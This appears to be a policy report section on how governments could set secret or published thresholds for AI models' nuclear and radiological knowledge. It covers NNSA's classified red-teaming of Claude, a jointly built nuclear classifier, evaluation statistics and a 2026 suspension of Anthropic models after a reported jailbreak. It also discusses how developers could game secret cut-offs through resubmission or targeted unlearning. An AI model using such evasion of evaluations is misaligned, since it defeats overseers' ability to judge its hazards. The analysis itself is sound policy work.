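A government laboratory can hold the answers, employ the people who understand them and store the transcripts. It can also use intelligence about what real groups are trying to find out. NNSA's laboratories may be able to check some answers by calculation, since the Department of Energy's *AI* page describes NNSA's extensive use of modelling and simulation to maintain existing weapons. Calculation would be more reliable than specialists' opinions, which differed when OpenAI asked specialists to rate o3-mini's conversations.

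Secrecy makes uplift studies harder, though. Volunteers without a clearance can't work with Restricted Data, and people who have a clearance are rarely novices. New recruits at a weapons laboratory could perhaps stand in for a state's young engineers, but no cleared group is an obvious substitute for amateurs. Secret testing therefore works best for question tests, red-teaming, and studies with trained users, who matter most for nuclear weapons.

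### The Atomic Energy Act as a possible trigger

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI models. If a model's answer contained instructions for a nuclear weapon, the developer might be communicating Restricted Data illegally, even if the model put it together from public sources. The Energy Secretary or the NRC could subpoena a developer they suspected of this, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break the law.

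They distinguish between two kinds of model. If a company runs a model on its own servers and can filter what it produces, perhaps only its answers would be secret. If people can download the model and retrieve the information, the weights themselves might be "born secret", and releasing them could be illegal.

On this reading, the United States already has a trigger for intervening over nuclear knowledge, and it doesn't depend on compute or revenue. But no one has tested it on a model, and it would make a poor capability threshold. A single secret fact could count as a violation however little it helped anyone, because the Act doesn't specify who the user is assumed to be, what to compare the model's help against, or how much help is too much.

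The Act does require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seems to have inferred the second condition from the article's content. Zhang and Henderson think a court could infer the same about a developer, especially one that had publicly warned of the risk, and they quote such a warning from Anthropic in October 2024. If they are right, a developer would be safer saying nothing about what its models might do, which would leave regulators less informed.

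They want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and to tell developers how to test for them. Private conversations with officials might be enough for a few large companies, but smaller ones need a known procedure. They also doubt whether restricting information will still be right once ordinary people can use models that reconstruct secrets. Governments might then do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

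### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. It prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

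The pilot shows that a company can give NNSA a commercial model for classified testing without NNSA revealing its secrets. Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, although it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore doesn't know what NNSA asked, how well Claude answered or what NNSA would have considered a bad result.

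In biology, by contrast, Anthropic has made a standard public. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 59% on a virology test on which experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic had decided that matching the experts' average would count as a notable capability. Outsiders can debate whether that standard is right because they know what it is. The card's section on weapons tests covers only chemical and biological risks.

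### The 2024 order to test

The White House made it official policy in October 2024 to test AI models for nuclear risk. Its *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the main contact for developers and put it in charge of unclassified testing. The institute's remit included cyber, biological and chemical risks but explicitly excluded nuclear risk, which went to the Energy Department.

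NSM-25 gave the Energy Department three deadlines, all of which fell after President Trump took office in January 2025.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop, mainly through NNSA, a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at a suitable classification level |
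| 21 July 2025, then at least yearly | Report to the President on each model tested, any corrective action needed and the quality of the test methods |

The memorandum required NNSA to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and secret information about threats. NNSA was to create automated tests, update them regularly and give human red teams a way to question the models. It also had to work out the legal and technical means of moving companies' models, downloadable models and the government's own models into these facilities. The evaluations would cover each model as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could improve its performance, which addresses much of the elicitation problem.

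For chemical and biological weapons, the White House asked only for a pilot project and a plan for future classified tests. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for an attempt to develop weapons. This is less of a problem for tests of nuclear knowledge, since the United States openly maintains nuclear weapons.

NSM-25 did not create a capability threshold. Developers took part voluntarily, and the memorandum didn't specify which models NNSA should test or what result would be unacceptable. The Energy Department could recommend corrective action, including steps to stop a model from disclosing Restricted Data, but the memorandum didn't require anyone to act on the recommendation. The yearly reports went only to the President and his officials, with no requirement for a public version.

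### The 2026 replacement

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The replacement, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, is mostly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Its public text contains no order to test models for nuclear or radiological knowledge.

A few of NSPM-11's provisions come close. It requires several agencies, including the Energy Department, to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, but their purpose is to protect American AI from theft and other threats. NSPM-11 also requires standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security, but those tests would show whether the systems work reliably for the government, not whether they could help someone build a bomb.

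An order to test AI models for nuclear risks may still exist, possibly in the classified annex to NSPM-11 due by 3 September 2026. The memorandum also leaves departments' legal powers intact, so NNSA may be able to continue testing without a presidential order. But NSM-25 publicly assigned the testing to one agency and set a timetable, and NSPM-11 does neither.

### What is known to continue

The evidence that NNSA still tests models is incomplete. The Department of Energy states that, through NNSA, it leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, but the statement is undated and appears to predate NSPM-11. In August 2025 Anthropic said it was continuing to work with NNSA on these evaluations, but its relations with the government have since deteriorated.

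In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology. The spokesperson did not say whether the review covered safety testing. Testing a model for danger differs from relying on it for government work, but both require access to the model.

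NSPM-11 seems to reflect that difference. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". NNSA could therefore test models from a company that the government refuses to buy from, though it is not clear whether it has done so. A nuclear threshold should not depend on whether the President is on good terms with the developer, since that does not change a model's knowledge of weapons.

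CAISI's testing has a firmer public basis. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models for national security risks before release, and CAISI reached further agreements with developers in May 2026. Now that NSM-25 is gone, no public presidential memorandum excludes nuclear risk from CAISI's remit, but CAISI would need NNSA's specialists and secure facilities to test for it properly.

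The UK has its own nuclear weapons scientists, so AISI could in principle arrange something similar. But when the British government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, it listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime as examples of the risks AISI would study, and didn't mention nuclear weapons. A 1958 agreement allows the UK and the US to share some nuclear weapons information, so they could perhaps design a test together and check each other's judgement.

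### The nuclear classifier

The nuclear filter that Anthropic built with NNSA is a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. They had to build it without NNSA sharing its secrets or Anthropic sharing its users' conversations.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build the classifier. They based their hundreds of test prompts on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked the results, then Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process.

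In a preliminary test, Anthropic found that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed were its only errors and made up 3.8% of all prompts.

Harmless prompts were therefore the minority, which weakens the claim of no false alarms. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

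In real use, nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of a million of them are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

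Anthropic found false alarms when it began monitoring a share of Claude's real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This result is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for real conversations.

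NNSA gave a company a useful list of warning signs without revealing the secrets behind it. Even without the classifier, a regulator could do the same after a classified test by telling a developer which kinds of question its model should stop answering.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and has a background in nuclear safety. She criticised the project in a *WIRED* article by Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. According to the institute's summary, she calls the promise of safety "security theater" because a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier protects nothing if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

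Her argument is also a problem for secret testing in general. If NNSA questions a model trained without any secret information and gets poor answers, the result doesn't show that NNSA's questions would catch a more dangerous model.

Anthropic and NNSA had given a partial answer before the article appeared. Anthropic presents the classifier as preparation for more capable models, which might provide dangerous technical knowledge that earlier ones could not. In 2024 Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the aim was to test AI's "ability to generate outputs" that could represent nuclear or radiological risks. A model can generate an answer that was not in its training data. Morland and Phillips similarly worked out answers that their sources did not contain, without access to secrets, so it would be rash to assume that no model ever could.

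Khlaaf is right that a poor score from a model that knows nothing provides little evidence about the quality of the test. NNSA could address this by training a copy of an open-weight model on Restricted Data, inside a secure facility, and checking whether the test could detect the difference. If the copy scored no better than the original, the test would be useless. If it scored much higher, a low score from another model would be stronger evidence that the model lacked dangerous knowledge. NSM-25's provision for testing fine-tuned models would have allowed this but didn't require it.

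The experiment would create a model that must never leave the facility, which is a serious drawback. A small model trained on only a few secrets would be less dangerous if stolen, and might be enough to check the test.

### A secret threshold for cyber abilities

The US government already has a capability trigger, but it covers only cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for setting that level. The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

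A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing system.

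A developer can tell on its own whether its model meets a compute threshold, but it has to ask the government to learn whether the model meets a secret cyber threshold. The think tank IAPS said the order left important questions unanswered, including how the government would identify covered models.

### The case for secrecy

A secret test can't leak into training data the way a public benchmark can. Secrecy also keeps attackers from using the test as a guide to what the government considers dangerous. The government has little legal choice but to keep tests on nuclear weapons design secret, because many of the answers are Restricted Data.

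Keeping the cut-off secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it without removing the wider danger, for example by making the model forget a few of the tested topics.

However, a developer that can submit a model repeatedly doesn't need to know the threshold to get past it. Test scores vary by chance, so a model close to the threshold will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If each version of a model has a 30% chance of passing by luck, independently of the others, a developer that submits five slightly different versions has an 83% chance of passing at least once. The government would have to limit resubmissions or count the most dangerous result among closely related versions.

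### The case for publication

If a rule is published, developers know the domain, the assumed user and the consequence, so they can test for the problem early and hire the right specialists. If it is secret, they may learn only weeks before release that a model meets it. Zhang and Henderson warn that a small company without contacts in Washington is likely to be the last to find out.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published test. The discrepancies in the Amazon study, including the doubt about whether its radiological result met its own rule, are known only because the researchers published their numbers. A secret study could contain the same errors, and only the agency that made them could notice.

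Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts secret AI evaluations with safety reviews of drugs, vehicles and building projects, for which governments publish at least some of the criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and journalists can later examine. The article warns that a secret process makes it easier for an administration to interfere with particular companies. The government's dispute with Anthropic makes that a realistic concern. If the NSA announced that a disfavoured company's model had crossed a secret threshold, nobody outside could check whether it had.

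The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its errors. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from among its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

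The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take extra time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The proposal would catch technical mistakes without revealing the test. It would be less effective against political pressure, since the same government funds the assessors and makes the decision.

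### Which parts of a nuclear threshold need to be secret

The arguments for keeping the questions and answers secret are strong, but the arguments for hiding most other parts of a threshold are much weaker. The table compares the cyber order with a possible nuclear version.

| Part | Executive Order 14409 | Possible nuclear version |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Public: advanced cyber capabilities | Publish the domain; keep the detailed list of topics secret |
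| Assumed user | Not stated | Publish the level of training; keep intelligence about real groups secret |
| Comparison | Not stated | Publish how many specialists took the test and how many had weapons experience |
| Measure | Secret | Publish the type and length of the test; keep the questions and answers secret |
| Cut-off | Secret | Publish it as a distance from the specialists' score |
| Consequence | Public: voluntary access for up to 30 days | Publish |

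Publishing the cut-off is the most debatable of these choices. If the questions stayed secret, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule such as "ten points below the specialists' median". A developer could still try to keep its model just under the cut-off, but it would have to estimate the model's score from other tests. Publishing would also show everyone how cautious the government was being, and a later administration could not quietly change the cut-off.

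Results for particular models are more sensitive than the threshold. If NNSA announced that one model had met its threshold and a rival had not, attackers would know which model to steal or which safeguards to attack. NNSA could give the developer its result privately and publish yearly totals of how many models it had tested and how many had met the threshold. NSM-25's yearly report, particularly its section on whether the test methods were adequate, would be a good template if the government also released a version without the secrets.

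The developer may also need to challenge NNSA's verdict. A few of its employees or lawyers would need clearances that cover Restricted Data, because the developer can't mount a proper challenge if none of its people can see the evidence.

### What would carry over from cyber to nuclear

The basic design of Executive Order 14409 would suit nuclear knowledge. An agency with the relevant secrets would write the test, set the threshold and examine models before release. For nuclear risk, that agency would be NNSA, which is part of the Energy Department. The White House does not name the department among the agencies that design the cyber process, so adding the word "nuclear" to the order would not be enough.

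The 30-day window also matches the time NSM-25 gave NNSA to complete its initial evaluations. But NSM-25's 30 days began only once NNSA had the model at the right classification level, and moving a new model into a secure facility could take much of the time the cyber order allows. Developers and NNSA would have to prepare for the transfer before the model was finished.

Early access for trusted partners would not carry over from cybersecurity to nuclear weapons design. A bank or water company can use a model that is good at finding software weaknesses to fix its own before criminals find them. There is no similar fix for the physics of a nuclear weapon, so giving more people access would only add risk. Operators of nuclear plants might still benefit from early warning of new ways to attack them.

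Nuclear abilities are also harder to test than cyber ones. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated computer network and see whether it gets in. They can't build a nuclear device that a model describes, so they have to rely on specialists' judgement and calculation. This makes a second opinion more useful in a nuclear test than in a cyber one.

The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are the natural places to look for an assessor. Like the centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, they are federally funded and have secure facilities, and one laboratory could write the test while another checked the verdicts. But NNSA funds them, and the Department of Energy says that NNSA is exploring using AI to speed up weapons development, from finding new materials to design and manufacturing. NNSA's weapons designers might therefore want to use a model that worries its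 testers. At least some assessors should come from outside NNSA, and they would need the same access to Restricted Data as the people whose work they checked.

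## Where should the line be drawn, and what should follow?

Wherever the threshold is set, evaluators will clear some hazardous models and flag some harmless ones. Lowering it reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide which mistake is worse, and by how much, and that depends on what happens to a model that reaches it.

### A screening test followed by a full evaluation

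In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 models are hazardous, and a cheap screening test flags 90% of the hazardous models and 20% of the harmless ones. It flags 235 models, but only 45 of them, or 19%, are hazardous. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when harmless models outnumber hazardous ones by 19 to one.

Evaluators then give the 235 flagged models a full evaluation, which catches 90% of the hazardous ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. If the evaluation's mistakes are independent of the screening test's, about 44 models remain flagged, and 91% of them are hazardous.

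| Group of models | Hazardous | Harmless | Share that is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the screening test | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Still flagged after the full evaluation | 40.5 | 3.8 | 91% |

If a government restricted every model that the screening test flagged, it would take 190 harmless models away from their users. If it only evaluated them, the same mistakes would lead to 190 unnecessary evaluations. The screening test is therefore good enough to trigger an evaluation but not an intervention. Restricting only the models that both tests flag would affect about four harmless ones.

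The two tests together miss nine or ten hazardous models, five of which pass the screening test and so never get the full evaluation. Giving all 1,000 models the full evaluation would miss only five, but it would require more than four times as many full evaluations and would wrongly flag 19 harmless models. A government could instead lower the screening cut-off. If the screening test then caught 98% of hazardous models and cleared only 60% of harmless ones, the two tests would miss about six hazardous models, but 429 models would need the full evaluation.

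The two tests may not be independent. If both use multiple-choice questions, for example, a model that has memorised a textbook could do misleadingly well on both. If the full evaluation wrongly flags 20% of the 190 harmless models instead of 2%, 38 of them stay flagged, and barely half of the models facing restriction are hazardous. The full evaluation should therefore use a different method from the screening test, such as written troubleshooting or a study with human participants.

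Models that give serious nuclear help may also be much rarer than one in 20. If only five of the 1,000 were hazardous, the same two tests would leave about eight flagged, only half of them hazardous. A regulator that doesn't know how common hazardous models are should get a second panel to confirm a result before imposing a long restriction.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The evidence a government needs before acting against a model depends on the loss each possible mistake would cause. If *p* is the probability that the model is hazardous, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the loss from acting against a harmless model. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, where *M* is the loss from leaving a hazardous model alone. Acting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

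Suppose that leaving a hazardous model alone is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary evaluation. Evaluation is then worthwhile whenever the probability of hazard exceeds about 2%, and a model flagged by the screening test has a 19% probability of being hazardous. If leaving a hazardous model alone is three times as bad as restricting a harmless one, restriction is worthwhile only above 25%. A model flagged by both tests exceeds that threshold, but a flag from the screening test alone isn't enough.

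Someone who takes nuclear risk very seriously may object that a ratio of three is far too low. With a ratio of ten, restriction becomes worthwhile above 9%, so the screening test alone would justify it. But a government can hold back an unreleased model for a few weeks while evaluators finish their work, then decide whether to impose a lasting restriction. A short delay does much less harm than a lasting restriction, and nobody yet depends on the model.

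### Baselines and safety margins

Raman and colleagues recommend drawing the line for CBRN uplift where a model gives "substantial" help, to leave a margin before the help becomes "severe". Under their proposal, a model would pose an intolerable risk if it met any of three conditions at any relevant stage of an attack.

| What evaluators measure | Proposed cut-off |
|---|---|
| Attacker's estimated chance of success | Rises by at least 25 percentage points |
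| Accuracy, completeness or another quality of the plan, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Rises by at least 25 points |
| Non-experts' performance compared with experts' | Gets at least halfway to expert level, with a gain of at least 10 points |

Suppose non-experts score 20% on a task without the model and experts score 70%. Under the halfway rule, the model reaches the line if it raises the non-experts' score to 45%. If the experts scored only 35%, halfway would be 27.5%, but a gain of 7.5 points would be too small to count.

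The 25-point figure matches a warning line Anthropic once used. Raman and colleagues call their cut-offs provisional and don't derive them from an estimate of expected harm, so a regulator could reasonably choose 15 or 35 instead. They treat a gain of about 10 points on a single measure as a reason to investigate further, and the Amazon study counts a gain of that size as material. A regulator could therefore use 10 points to trigger an evaluation and 25 to trigger an intervention.

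The success-probability rule suits nuclear smuggling even less than the Amazon study's ten-point rule did, because the estimated chance of success with the model was only 8%. A nuclear threshold would be better based on the other two measures.

The right baseline depends on the assumed user. Raman and colleagues think a web search is a suitable comparison for attackers with little technical education. For more capable attackers, they suggest adding textbooks and technical documents that are not on the open internet. This second baseline is more realistic for a state's nuclear engineers, because an engineer with a good library may gain little from a model that greatly helps someone with only a search engine.

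Raman and colleagues would make the margin widest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release. They also suggest drawing a firm line earlier for CBRN than for cyber threats, because new physical defences are harder, slower and more expensive to produce than software patches. If a study's confidence interval overlaps the line, they recommend a larger study.

Their caution is harder to defend for novices seeking nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that giving novices knowledge of CBRN weapons might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of getting the materials, but they set the line conservatively because reliable risk estimates are lacking. This caution makes sense for radiological weapons, but for nuclear weapons it would lead a regulator to restrict models over help that almost no novice could use.

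They also hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits against risks only below the line. This is hard to combine with a wide safety margin, since a model within the margin may be both useful and fairly safe. They partly resolve this by accepting that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of an immediate halt.

### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds?

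Koessler and colleagues would base the decision mostly on capability, although Raman and colleagues present them as arguing for thresholds defined primarily by risk. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, makes a similar argument to Koessler and colleagues in its comments on NIST's draft guidance. It opposes deciding whether to release a model by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold, and wants the guidance to allow thresholds based on capabilities and adequate safeguards. Developers have mostly taken this approach, and METR lists capability thresholds among the common elements of the twelve policies it compared.

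The main argument against relying on capability alone is that a capability threshold contains a hidden decision about risk. An invented example shows how to make that decision visible. Suppose a government is willing to accept one additional successful radiological attack every 100 years, and expects someone to attempt one every five years. If every attacker uses the model, and the model doesn't encourage more attempts, it may raise the chance of success by at most five percentage points:

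0.2 attempts a year × 0.05 = 0.01 additional attacks a year

At the same rate of attempts, a 25-point cut-off would allow nearly one additional attack every 20 years. A government that adopted it without doing this calculation might accept far more risk than it intended.

The same calculation shows why risk estimates can't determine the cut-off. If the true rate of attempts might be anything from one every 20 years to four every five years, the permissible gain ranges from 20 points down to 1.25. Real estimates can be just as uncertain. Raman and colleagues cite a Gryphon Scientific estimate that accidental laboratory releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed the assumptions behind it.

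A government can still use risk to check a capability threshold. It could publish the threshold along with the rate of attempts and the tolerable harm it assumed, so that others could see which assumption they dispute. The threshold should be stricter if evaluators have examined only a few of the ways a model could cause harm, a point Raman and colleagues take from Koessler and colleagues. For example, a regulator that has studied only nuclear smuggling should reserve some of its risk allowance for the chance that a model helps with weapons design or sabotage.

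Raman and colleagues also argue that companies shouldn't decide how much risk the public must accept. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### Five consequences

A government could use five consequences, each requiring different evidence, instead of a threshold that leads straight from no action to a ban. The table shows one possible arrangement for nuclear and radiological knowledge.

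| Consequence | Evidence required | What the developer must do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Screening score close to the cut-off | Report the score and how it tested the model | Once the government has reviewed the report |
| Government evaluation | Screening score at or above the cut-off | Provide the model with its safeguards switched off | When evaluators give their verdict, by a fixed deadline |
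| Required safeguards | Full evaluation finds serious help to the assumed user | Add filters, checks on users or protection against theft | When a later test shows they are no longer necessary |
| Delay | Evaluation is unfinished, or safeguards fail testing | Postpone release or limit it to approved users | When the model passes, or the deadline expires |
| Suspension | A released model gives serious help and its safeguards have failed | Withdraw access | When repaired safeguards pass a new test |

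The government wouldn't have to apply these consequences in this order. Delay could accompany an evaluation, and most models would never get beyond notice. Each consequence also needs a condition for ending it, because without one, a prolonged evaluation becomes a ban that nobody had to justify.

In one example of delay, OpenAI postponed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". Published criteria for approving users would partly answer his objection.

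Suspension works only if the developer can still control the model. For open-weight models, any serious intervention therefore has to come before release, which justifies a lower cut-off for delaying release.

The burden of proof could also change when a model is released. Raman and colleagues want developers to show before release that a model is safe, with evidence that regulators can check. That is reasonable while only the developer has access to the model. Once people depend on it, a government that wants to suspend it should have to show what has gone wrong.

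### Hazard categories and biosafety levels

The US Energy Department already grades its own nuclear facilities by hazard. An accident at a Hazard Category 1 facility could have significant consequences beyond the site. In Category 2 the significant consequences could spread within the site, and in Category 3 they would be only local. All three categories need a documented safety analysis, with more detail where the hazard is greater.

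For most facilities, the category depends largely on how much radioactive material is present. Staff divide the amount of each material by its threshold quantity and add up the fractions. If a building holds 60% of the threshold quantity of one material and 50% of another, the total is 110%, so the building exceeds the threshold even though neither material does alone.

Biosafety levels, which US health agencies use in their guidance for laboratories, depend less on quantity. Each of the four levels combines working practices, safety equipment and building design. Laboratories choose a level based on the organism and the work they plan to do with it. An organism may require stricter precautions if a procedure is likely to spread it through the air.

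Both systems link a hazard level to precautions that people know in advance. NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories could set similar levels for AI models. NIST would specify how to run and report the tests, and the laboratories would provide nuclear specialists and classified questions. A low level might cover models that explain textbook physics, while a high level might cover models that solve weapons-specific problems for trained engineers. Each model would need separate nuclear and radiological levels.

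Counting knowledge like radioactive material would not work, because different kinds of knowledge don't add up in the same way. For example, adding a model's scores of 60% on enrichment and 50% on weapons design doesn't produce a meaningful total. If an attacker needs both, a model's strength in one may be useless when it is weak in the other.

A quantity of plutonium stays much the same whoever owns it, but a model's danger depends on its user, tools and safeguards, so it could change even if the model does not. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but may be unable to measure a model's hazardous knowledge if the model refuses to answer questions.

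Models are also much easier to copy and move. The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement relies on tracking physical inventories. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing.

Biosafety levels are a better template because they depend on the activity as well as the material. But they are designed for laboratories that keep the organism inside, while a developer wants to give its model to millions of people. They would therefore work better for storing and testing a dangerous model before release than for deciding whether to release it.

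### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off access to both models for all users.

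The apparent reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. InfoQ (2026) relays reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about one in Fable 5. Anthropic described it as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government hasn't published its evidence, so Anthropic's account is only one side.

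According to Gizmodo, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited export rules that allow controls where there is "an unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, and didn't mention cybersecurity. Lutnick gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that this was an "is informed" order, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to the essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from a foreigner.

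Nuclear knowledge might give the government a stronger legal basis for such an order. Just Security, a website on law and security, notes that a 2018 export-control law lets the Commerce Department privately tell companies that they need a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. A model that helped foreign engineers design a nuclear device would fit that description better than one that finds software bugs. The government would still have to show that the model's answers were exports.

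On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some trusted US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic promised new filters against harmful cyber requests and agreed to give the government access to models before release. While the company refined the filters, they would also divert some harmless users' routine programming work to an older model.

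### No published threshold

No published capability threshold governed the suspension. "Unacceptable risk" is a legal standard, but it doesn't specify what a model must be able to do, how to test it or what to compare it with. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who wrote that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called it a "standardless export letter".

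Executive Order 14409 couldn't have supplied the standard, because President Trump had signed it only ten days earlier and agencies had until 1 August to set its cyber threshold. The administration finished its testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. So developers outside the process still couldn't tell what might lead to another suspension.

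The order also received little internal checking. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that it had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). If an order concerned nuclear knowledge, skipping that review would mean acting without the Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear weapons specialists.

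Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. Its main objection was that suspending models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. The company has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. A rule that suspends any model with a jailbreak would block almost all harmless models along with the hazardous ones. A workable rule would need to depend on how much dangerous help a jailbreak releases and how easily others can repeat it. After the suspension, Anthropic began developing a scale of this kind for rating jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

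Its argument that other models could find the same flaws is weaker. If they could, suspending one model would do little to protect anyone, but that model's help could still be harmful.

The government also seems to have intervened before evaluating the model. A reported jailbreak is a good reason to examine a model closely, but the Commerce Department suspended access first. Lutnick later said the department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Suspending access first would be defensible if officials had strong evidence of imminent and serious harm, since a released model can do damage while evaluators work, but they have not published any such evidence.

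The criteria for lifting the suspension were no clearer than those for imposing it. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. None of these is a test result, so another company facing a similar order would not know what test its model had to pass.
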